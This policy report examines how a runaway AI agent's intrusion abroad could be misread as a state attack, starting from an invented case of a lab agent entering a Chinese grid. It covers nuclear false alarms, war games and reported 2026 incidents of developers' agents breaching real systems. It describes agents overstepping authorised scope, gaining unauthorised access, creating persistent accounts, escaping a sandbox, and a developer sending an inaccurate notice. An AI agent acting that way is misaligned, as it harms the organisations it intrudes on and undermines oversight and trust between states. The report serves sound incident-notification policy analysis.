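# How great powers can avoid mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack

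## How a runaway AI agent could be taken for an attack

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. A runaway agent, which officials and the press often call "rogue AI", is one that acts outside what its developer or operator authorised. When a runaway agent breaks into computers abroad, the government there may conclude that a rival government has attacked it. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow similarly feared that an accident or a false alarm would start a war that neither had chosen, so they set up direct links and agreements about accidents. The United States and China took a similar first step in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

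### A weekend at a power company

The following case is invented, but none of its steps is far-fetched. An American laboratory in California is testing how well a new agent can break into computers. The staff have built a practice network that imitates a power company's. The agent's task is to reach the part that controls the substations and copy a line of text hidden there. The staff start the exercise at 6 p.m. on a Friday, which is 9 a.m. on Saturday in China, and go home. The practice network is supposed to be cut off from the internet, but somebody has set a firewall rule wrongly and left it connected.

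By 7 p.m. the agent has failed several times on the practice target. It searches the web for the control software's manual and finds the login page of a real power company in a Chinese province. The company runs the same software and has never changed the factory password. The agent logs in. Nothing in its instructions distinguishes the practice target from the real company, so it carries on with the exercise.

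By 9 p.m., noon in China, the agent has moved from the company's office computers into the control network, whose machines open and close circuit breakers. It copies the network diagrams and reads the breaker settings, but doesn't switch anything off. It also creates an administrator account so that it can get back in if the connection drops.

At 10 p.m. the new account sets off an alarm. The company's engineers trace the connection to an American cloud provider, which rents out computers by the hour, and block the addresses it came from. Within minutes the agent reconnects from different American addresses. A program that retries failed steps would behave this way, but so would a skilled intruder who knew the company had noticed him.

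By 1 a.m. officials in Beijing have a report that an intruder working from the United States holds detailed plans of a province's grid, can cut the power, and has evaded one attempt at removal. If they call Washington, American officials will truthfully say they know nothing about it, but they would say the same if they had ordered the operation. Nobody at the laboratory reads the logs until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours after the exercise began.

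The laboratory has suffered a loss of control, meaning that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct or stop it. This can happen even when the system does not resist them. One command from the staff would probably have ended the episode, but all weekend nobody who could give it knew there was a reason to.

Beijing's response in those hours could make matters much worse. It might lodge a protest or cut the grid off from outside networks, and neither step would threaten anybody. It might also send its own hackers into an American power company to gain equivalent leverage. Washington still doesn't know about the agent, so American officials would see that intrusion as unprovoked and respond as if China had made the first move. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can happen by mistake as well as on purpose. Automated defenses could speed this up.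 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before it understood what had happened.

A runaway Chinese agent could also be mistaken for an attack on the United States. The Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites a finding by the American firm Frontier Security that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which developers test a system) during cybersecurity testing. In September, the Chinese government warned in a new version of its AI safety framework that AI's development could exceed human control. Eric Xu,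 the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese models are advanced enough yet to face the risks that American companies debate. If they are not, a runaway agent is more likely to be American for now. According to the column, worrying behaviour from Chinese agents is probably a matter of time, given how much Chinese companies are investing in them.

### Where it came from, who controlled it, what anybody intended

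Everything the agent did inside the power company could be explained in more than one way. A spy would copy the network diagrams to learn how the grid works. A military planner would want the diagrams and the spare account to be able to black out the province on the first day of a war. The agent took both because the exercise called for them. The copied files and typed commands would look alike in all three cases. Investigators could also infer little from the absence of damage, since spies and saboteurs who are waiting to act leave the lights on too, while an accident could cause a blackout.

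Past experience pushes anyone reading such evidence toward hostile explanations. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* quotes Trump telling Fox News in December 2026, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Each government will therefore more readily suspect spying than an escaped laboratory test when an unexplained intruder comes from the other's territory.

Attribution means finding out which machine, which people and which government are behind an intrusion. Someone who says an attack "came from the United States" is treating these three questions as one, though each needs a separate answer.

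Engineers can establish within the hour that the addresses in the power company's logs belong to machines on American soil. But these are only the last machines in a chain, so their location doesn't show who was using them. A criminal in a third country can rent a computer in Oregon as easily as a laboratory in California can.

Control is harder to establish, because investigators often look to an intruder's tools for clues about who is using them, and AI tools may offer few. A recent example is Artex, an open-source program that uses AI to automate the stages of a break-in. In December 2026 the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that hackers with suspected links to China had used Artex against systems of the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Beijing rejected the charge. But by early November, according to Gulf News, researchers had already counted more than 1,600 Artex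 control consoles exposed on the internet, so an investigator who finds Artex on a server learns how the intruder got in but little about who it was. An FBI alert about the tool that month did not tie it to China or to those breaches. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used Artex on hundreds of organisations, but that does not establish who broke into the American agencies.

When the hackers are human, investigators who establish who controlled them can usually infer most of the intent as well, because a ministry's employee seldom breaks into a foreign power grid by accident. That inference is unreliable with a runaway agent. The Chinese investigators could correctly identify the cloud provider, the laboratory and even the employee who started the exercise, and still be wrong about whether the American government intended the intrusion, which is what matters most to Beijing.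 The agent had a goal in the thin sense that its actions served to find a line of text, but no person intended to enter a Chinese power company.

A state could also mistake a deliberate intrusion for the work of a runaway agent. The Artex allegations suggest that a state can use AI to spy deliberately, so proving that an AI system carried out an intrusion does not prove that nobody ordered it.

### Four causes, and what a notice can do about each

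The traces at the power company could have any of four causes: a malfunction, misuse by criminals or other non-state actors, theft of the model by a third party, or an operation ordered by a government. The main remedy available is incident notification, in which one government tells another about a dangerous event under terms agreed beforehand. The cause matters because notification suits some of these cases much better than others.

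A malfunction here means any harmful act by an AI system that no government or other human actor intended. The invented case is a malfunction, and a notice can do the most good there because the laboratory has the instructions it gave the agent, a record of every command, the addresses in use and a way to switch the agent off, all of which Beijing lacks. According to AsiaOne, Jiang proposes a hotline over which one government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hours, an honest official may only be able to say that the operation is still under investigation, but that would at least give Beijing a reason to wait.

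With misuse, somebody does intend the harm. A gang might use an agent to attack a Chinese power company and demand a ransom. Washington could truthfully tell Beijing that the gang does not work for it, and could offer to shut down the rented machines and look for the people responsible. But Washington may know little more than the Chinese investigators do, and a government with something to hide would find it convenient to blame private criminals. Notifying Beijing helps somewhat, mainly if arrests or other visible action follow.

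The situation is stranger if a model is stolen. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run it on other machines. An attack by the copy could bear the marks of an American laboratory's model even though neither the laboratory nor the American government could see or stop it. A warning on the day of the theft would give the other side reason to be careful about what it infers from a later attack, whereas the same information would sound like an excuse if it came after the attack.

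Outsiders cannot easily judge how exposed the laboratories are. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing unspecified security reviews, reported that the models of Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Anthropic replied that the research organisation RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems.

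If a government ordered the attack, notification does not help and may do harm. The attacker has no reason to send a true notice and a good reason to send a false one, blaming a laboratory accident while its operation continues. The same message that would calm Beijing after a malfunction would also serve as cover for an attack, so under any notification scheme, the receiving government cannot simply agree in advance to believe the notices it receives.

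A real incident may be partly deliberate and partly accidental. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, lists three ways in which an autonomous system could go wrong, according to AsiaOne: it could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's influence. As an example of the second, suppose an intelligence agency sends an agent to read e-mail at another country's ministry, and the agent goes on into the power grid, which nobody told it to touch. The agency ordered the spying but did not intend the grid intrusion. To notify the other country honestly about the intrusion, the government would have to admit to the spying, so officials might decide to stay silent.

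### What changed in 2026

Specialists had worried about accidents like this for years. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) warned that weapon systems on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and even respond automatically. The concern then was mostly about military machines, but in 2026 the trouble came from commercial laboratories. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in September the Australian government disclosed that they had also got into its healthcare system.

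Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, asked in an interview with Channel 4 News what would happen if the next incident were an American agent hacking a Chinese website, or the reverse. She argued that the two governments need a channel for convincing each other that the agents are acting on their own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the same programme that low trust makes such an event more dangerous, because people would ask, "Is it really something wrong with the AI model or some deliberate action?" Xiao had written in a June essay for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile intent, and that the ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis.

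(AI can mislead the side that is doing the judging as well. Earlier in 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot's help, according to a CNN investigation that NDTV recounts in *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026). No agent had run away there; the people reading the evidence had a bad tool.)

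The channel that the two governments agreed on in September is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. Such measures include notification agreements and hotlines, which are standing direct communication links between governments for use in a crisis. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that these measures are voluntary and non-binding, and that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. The arrangements are easy to accept because neither country gives up any AI capability, but nothing would compel an official to answer the phone that weekend or to tell the truth.

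Much about the channel was still unsettled in November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu wanted to know whether the text defines an "incident" and who is at each end of the channel. Xi was still calling for stronger communication on AI's safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

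### The tasks on each side

For the weekend at the power company to end harmlessly, people in both countries would have to do several things, roughly in sequence. The laboratory must discover within hours that its agent has left the test, and tell its own government. Washington then needs a link to Beijing that works on a Saturday, with someone at the other end who has the authority to answer. It also needs a notification threshold, an agreed test of when an event is serious enough to report, or its officials may spend the night arguing over whether to admit anything. Those officials must also decide what to tell the Chinese while their own knowledge is still incomplete.

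Investigators in China, meanwhile, have to search the intrusion itself for signs of whether it is a malfunction or an attack, without waiting for a call that may never come. If a notice does arrive, their government must decide whether to believe it. Either way, the government has to hold off retaliating long enough for the laboratory, the cloud provider and the power company's engineers to shut the agent out.

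## What false alarms and war games show about escalation

No government is known to have retaliated against another over a runaway agent, so nobody can calculate how often such a mistake would lead to a counterattack, and the evidence has to come from related cases. During the Cold War, warning systems several times showed nuclear attacks that were not happening, and officers had minutes to decide whether to believe them. Researchers have also put officials, students and members of the public into imagined cyber crises and recorded what they chose. In most of these studies participants tended to show restraint, but few of the scenarios resembled the one at the Chinese power company.

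### Three nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war took off without him.

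National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House staff member, on what happened next. At three in the morning a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked the aide to confirm the launch first. The aide rang back with a figure of 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, the aide rang a third time: the other warning systems had detected no launch. (Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013) places these calls in the alarm of June 1980 instead. Silent sensors ended that one too.)

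According to the Archive, technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Newspapers had reported instead that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake.

A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents probably caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. One of NORAD's computers routinely sent out messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally a row of zeros. In the early hours some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Commanders then checked the satellite and radar data directly, saw nothing unusual, and called off further action.

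Three days later, on 6 June, the same false data appeared while NORAD was running the computers to find the fault. Some bomber crews started their engines again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, reports that officers stopped the alarm at a lower level this time, before it led to the type of conference call used to assess the threat on 3 June.

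The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in an early-warning bunker near Moscow, saw a signal that an American missile had taken off, then signals of four more. Only the new warning satellites had detected anything. Ground radars could not confirm or refute the launches until the missiles rose above the horizon, several minutes later. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false without waiting for the radars. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had not fully trusted the new system, and that he could not imagine the Americans starting a nuclear war with only five missiles. The radars then found nothing. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The account of Petrov's reasoning comes mainly from Petrov himself, and his report would have passed through other officers before any decision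 to launch, so the claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far.

### Why the same checks might not work for a cyber incident

The American false alarms ended when officers checked a second, independent set of sensors. This worked because they needed to know whether any missiles existed. At the power company, a second sensor would only confirm that the intruder is in the control network. Beijing needs to know whether anybody in Washington ordered the intrusion, and no sensor can detect that. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 is a closer nuclear parallel, because Russian crews detected it correctly but feared it might be an American missile.

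People can still question an alarm during a cyber incident, but they need something to judge it by. Petrov could compare the five missiles on his screen with the hundreds he expected in a real attack. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives another example in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026). As a new lieutenant in South Korea, she watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack, and the first time something moved south she was ready to call the general. A more experienced colleague stopped her because he knew how the few sensors working at that hour tended to malfunction. She doubts she could make such a judgement today, with so many more sensors, and thinks she would end up believing either everything or nothing. Officials looking at an intrusion by an AI agent would have even less experience to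 guide them. They already misjudge human intruders. Some American officials suspected Iraq of the 1998 break-ins known as Solar Sunrise, which turned out to be the work of teenagers.

The main advantage a government has in a cyber incident, compared with a missile alarm, is time. Brzezinski had minutes because the missiles, if real, would soon have landed. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid can disconnect the affected machines and take days to investigate. But a runaway agent keeps producing evidence against its home country until somebody stops it, whereas people know a missile alarm was false within about half an hour, when nothing explodes.

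The three alarms also don't prove that the checks are reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, points out that officers might have been jumpier if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations with Moscow had been worse. Journalists in 1980 also asked whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response. An American defence official could only say he hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

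The governments did not handle the aftermath of the 1979 alarm well either, even though it had harmed nobody. Five days after it, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous. He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the alarm at the time. Carter's officials replied that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained that the answer was polemical.

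### RAND's exercise with a runaway AI

The closest thing to a rehearsal of the power-company problem is a RAND exercise, although in it the United States is the victim and the damage is far worse. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, with a facilitator as national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

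The players first learn that a huge cyberattack has hit the United States through its driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In every run, the players argued over the culprit, and their advice to the president depended on the answer. The suspects included China, terrorists and a runaway AI agent. If China was responsible, the players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a runaway agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The players regarded these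 responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help with computer networks.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. But they said uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses. A government in that position may not wait for proof of who attacked it.

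A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were still spreading through networks around the world and had begun to take over factories. Players in all four runs then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about runaway AI to be in place before the crisis, so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat when they needed to coordinate. They also wanted some way to tell whether an AI agent's attack was an accident. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so an ordinary phone line might be useless.

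The exercise is good evidence of how much the suspected culprit matters to American officials and analysts, but poor evidence of how likely they would be to retaliate, because Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China or favoured force. All the players were advising an American president, so the exercise could not show how Beijing would interpret Washington's actions. Nor did the players have to decide whether to believe a message from Beijing. The organisers told them the truth in the second half, which real officials could not count on. RAND also deliberately chose an extreme loss of control, in which the agents have no owner who can switch them off, unlike the agent in the power company.

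Girven says RAND uses the wider series of 52 runs across nine scenarios to prepare decision-makers rather than to predict what they will do.

Two newer simulations come close to this subject, but neither tests it directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. The software sometimes replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew the move was an accident, and the opponent saw just the action. This closely resembles the position of two governments after an agent escapes. None of the models chose to give way or withdraw in any of the games; at most they reduced the violence. But this is weak evidence about human leaders, because Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were much more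 aggressive than national security experts in an imagined US-China crisis.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses an exercise about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The exercise has roles for the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, but nobody in it decides whether a state should retaliate. The players follow a fixed script because the experiment is meant to test AI systems as referees.

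### Why cyber operations have seldom led to war

Research on ordinary cyber operations is more reassuring. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider reviews studies of large sets of real cases, wartime cyber operations, war games and surveys. She finds they all suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and can sometimes have a calming effect.

A confrontation between the United States and Iran in June 2019 is a good example. Iran had attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone. Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because he feared that casualties would escalate the conflict, but he allowed a cyber operation that disrupted Iranian computer systems. According to War on the Rocks, Iran's leader then blocked any large, direct retaliation and limited the response to cyber operations. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) explain such restraint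 by arguing that cyber operations usually do limited damage, so a government will rarely answer one with bombs or missiles.

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen have argued for years that cyber operations do not lead to escalation. In their survey experiments, people chose from a wide range of responses to an imagined military crisis, and those who picked a cyber option more often than not did so to calm the crisis. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports similar results from war games and a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred offensive action. In the games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments. Washington would hope for that response during the weekend at the power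 company, although people playing Chinese leaders may not behave as Chinese leaders would.

In an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack that did the same harm. As they describe in Good Authority, a political science website, almost 1,100 people each read about an attack on American infrastructure. The researchers varied whether it was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and how bad the consequences were. When the attack had killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one. Even so, a president who wanted to order airstrikes after such a cyberattack would have considerable public support.

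The largest of the war games is also the most useful for thinking about a misread incident. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams, held at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims the region. In the second, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces.

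The researchers randomly split the teams into four groups. Teams in the first were told they had a cyber weapon that could probably disable the neighbour's nuclear command, the networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Teams in the second were told the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third group was told both things, and the fourth was told neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
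|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The teams with the cyber weapon took more risks than those with only the weakness. Many theorists had expected the reverse, since a state that may lose control of its nuclear weapons has a reason to use them early. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. In the second scenario, more than four fifths of the teams with the cyber weapon used it. Many combined it with plans for air or missile strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces, even though they knew that its effects were uncertain.

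In her interview with Texas National Security Review, Schneider says that uncertainty about cyberattacks confused her players and slowed them down, and that she has come to worry more about misplaced certainty. For a runaway agent, this suggests that Beijing would be more dangerous if it blamed the wrong culprit with confidence than while it was still unsure who was behind the intrusion. The game does not prove this, because the players knew from the start who their enemy was and were overconfident only about their own weapon.

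Military retaliation seems unlikely if an intrusion killed nobody and happened in a quiet period. The same can't be said of a cyber response, because many of these studies count it as restraint when a state hacks back instead of using force, as Iran did in 2019. By that standard, even a mistaken Chinese intrusion into an American power company would count as restraint.

### What could break the pattern

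The record of restraint comes mostly from human operations in fairly calm conditions. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. Since the end of the Cold War, they say, these operations have often relieved pressure by giving leaders a less-than-lethal option, but the risks could change quickly if relations between the states changed. On this view, a decade of restraint is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if an American agent entered its grid during a confrontation over Taiwan. The argument is plausible and fits the RAND players' thoughts of the Taiwan Strait, but there are few real crises to test it against.

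Uncertainty about who is behind an attack could worsen a crisis as well as calm it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues, from reasoning rather than data, that AI could make confident attribution impossible and turn a minor crisis into a major war. In an experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) tested how certain the public must be about the attacker before it supports an economic, diplomatic or military response. The threshold was about 60 per cent, though it varied with the attacker's identity, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024). A government that acted whenever it was exactly 60 per cent sure would blame the wrong party four times in ten. Leaders may demand better evidence than voters do, especially before using force.

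Survey evidence suggests that when an agent harms a hospital, deaths are the main danger. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes research by Leal and Musgrave in which people wanted harsher retaliation as the harm increased, and the harshest when many people had died. Billions of dollars in economic damage provoked about as strong a response as several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. An agent that locked a hospital's billing records might therefore cause no more anger than one that did the same to a bank, while an agent that shut down ventilators would be far more dangerous. There is little real-world evidence about the second case, since Kreps and Schneider knew of no cyberattack that had directly killed anybody when they published their results.

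Nuclear command poses a different problem because the same satellites and communication links may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A government that finds an intruder in such a network could conclude that a rival is preparing to disable its nuclear weapons, even if the intruder was after something else. An agent looking for a line of text would have no reason to avoid that network. Schneider considers attacks that make leaders distrust their own data the most dangerous. This view rests on theory and on knowledge of how the networks work. The war games support it only partly, since the teams that feared for their nuclear command did not fire first.

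There is least evidence about the effects of machine speed. The RAND players had two hours to talk, and the teams in Schneider's games had about three. Neither exercise set one country's automated defences against another's, so they don't show whether people would intervene in time. The nuclear games suggest that frightened leaders might voluntarily give up some human control. Several teams that feared for their nuclear command wanted to automate the decision to launch or hand it to lower-ranking officers. One team in the first scenario told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or any successful attack on its command network. Under that order, a runaway agent that disabled the network could have started a nuclear war.

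## Finding out that a domestic agent has entered a foreign system

American officials could not have warned Beijing during the invented weekend at the power company, because nobody had told them about the break-in. Before they can send a warning, the developer has to notice the break-in and tell an official, who then has to decide whether to pass the news on. These steps can take a long time. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Australia is an American ally and the agent did little damage, but documents that Canberra later released show that OpenAI's first message arrived 84 days after the break-in.

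### How a company learns what its agent did

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company should handle such news. The first sign may come from an automated monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff judge whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams then contain it and investigate its cause, scope and impact. The company also checks whether the law requires it to report the incident and, if so, bases the report on what it learned from the investigation and repairs.

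A company that investigates before it reports can give a regulator a fairly complete account. But this order is wrong for a government with an intruder in its power grid, because the government would be choosing its response while the developer was still investigating.

Information can also fail to pass from one team to another. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw warning signs in late May, but that their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident in July.

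How fast a company finds out depends largely on whether it monitors its agents as they work or searches the records afterwards. A live alarm can reach an employee while the agent is still inside the foreign system, whereas searching old records is slower because there are so many of them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's security team reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company learned of the Australian breach through that search.

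### Eighty-four days in the Medicare case

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published figures. When the agent had trouble finding them, it got into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and read internal files in search of the figures. OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached anybody's medical records.

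Information Age used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct much of what followed. The access took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The count of days below starts from the American date.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
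|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the service offline | 89 |
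| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in | 93 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives Australian officials a technical briefing | 96 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the break-in public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney | 110 |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the break-in for most of the first 55 days, even though it happened during working hours for the company's security team in San Francisco, late on a Thursday morning. The company might never have looked without the Hugging Face incident in July.

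OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least another 29 days before the Australian government did. About a week before the government found out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary disclosures and should probably have consulted more people.

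The same review found activity at three other Australian public bodies that was hard to classify. At one, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, but the statistics they downloaded appear to have been public anyway. At another, OpenAI could not tell whether the agency had meant the information to be accessible. But the Medicare break-in was much clearer, and OpenAI could have reported it first.

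The notice was also inaccurate, despite the extra month. According to the email of 10 September to Services Australia, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials. At the end of the month, the company said publicly that the model had retrieved some. Australia could treat this as a correction, but a rival government might well have concluded that the earlier account was a lie.

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where members of the public report weaknesses in the agency's websites. Staff check that inbox once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They treated it as a website fault, tested it over several days and rated its impact as low. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, heard on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard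 on the ninth. Even then, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing on 22 September.

An American agency could mishandle a report from an American laboratory in the same way. If the first person to read it sees only a software fault, the report may never reach the officials who talk to other governments. In this case OpenAI wrote directly to Australia, and Information Age's timeline mentions no American official.

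At the hearing, Kwon said that the break-ins should not have happened and that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also quotes him saying the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify the affected parties immediately, before it fully understands what happened, and to keep them updated.

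Australia's security agencies had not detected the break-in, and Albanese wanted an inquiry into why. Their failure kept the case calm, because if they had found the intruder in early July, they would have seen an unexplained break-in from abroad, and OpenAI would have known no more than they did. Australia would probably have given an ally the benefit of the doubt, but the United States could not expect the same from China.

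OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and expanded its monitoring, which it claims would have caught the Medicare agent and paged its staff. One case provides a little evidence for this. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. That is much faster than 84 days, but it would still be too slow for the power company, since officials in Beijing had a report within seven hours.

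### What other developers found and whom they told

OpenAI is not the only company to have found such an incident late. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all reported similar ones months after they had happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. (Misalignment is the industry's word for behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended.)

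Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the tests as far back as April, so the public may have learned of the earliest case more than three months after it happened. News reports did not name the organisations, so a foreign government reading them could not tell whether any were on its territory. Australia got an answer only in October, when Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar break-ins at Australian government websites.

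The Google case differs because the public can use the model involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Gemini, the company's consumer AI model, hacked several systems. The developer of such a model may first have to establish whether a customer asked for the break-in. If one did, the incident is misuse rather than malfunction.

Outsiders have sometimes forced disclosure. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion at the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them publicly. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a disused German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI officials knew but did not disclose it, and the public found out from Reuters in September.

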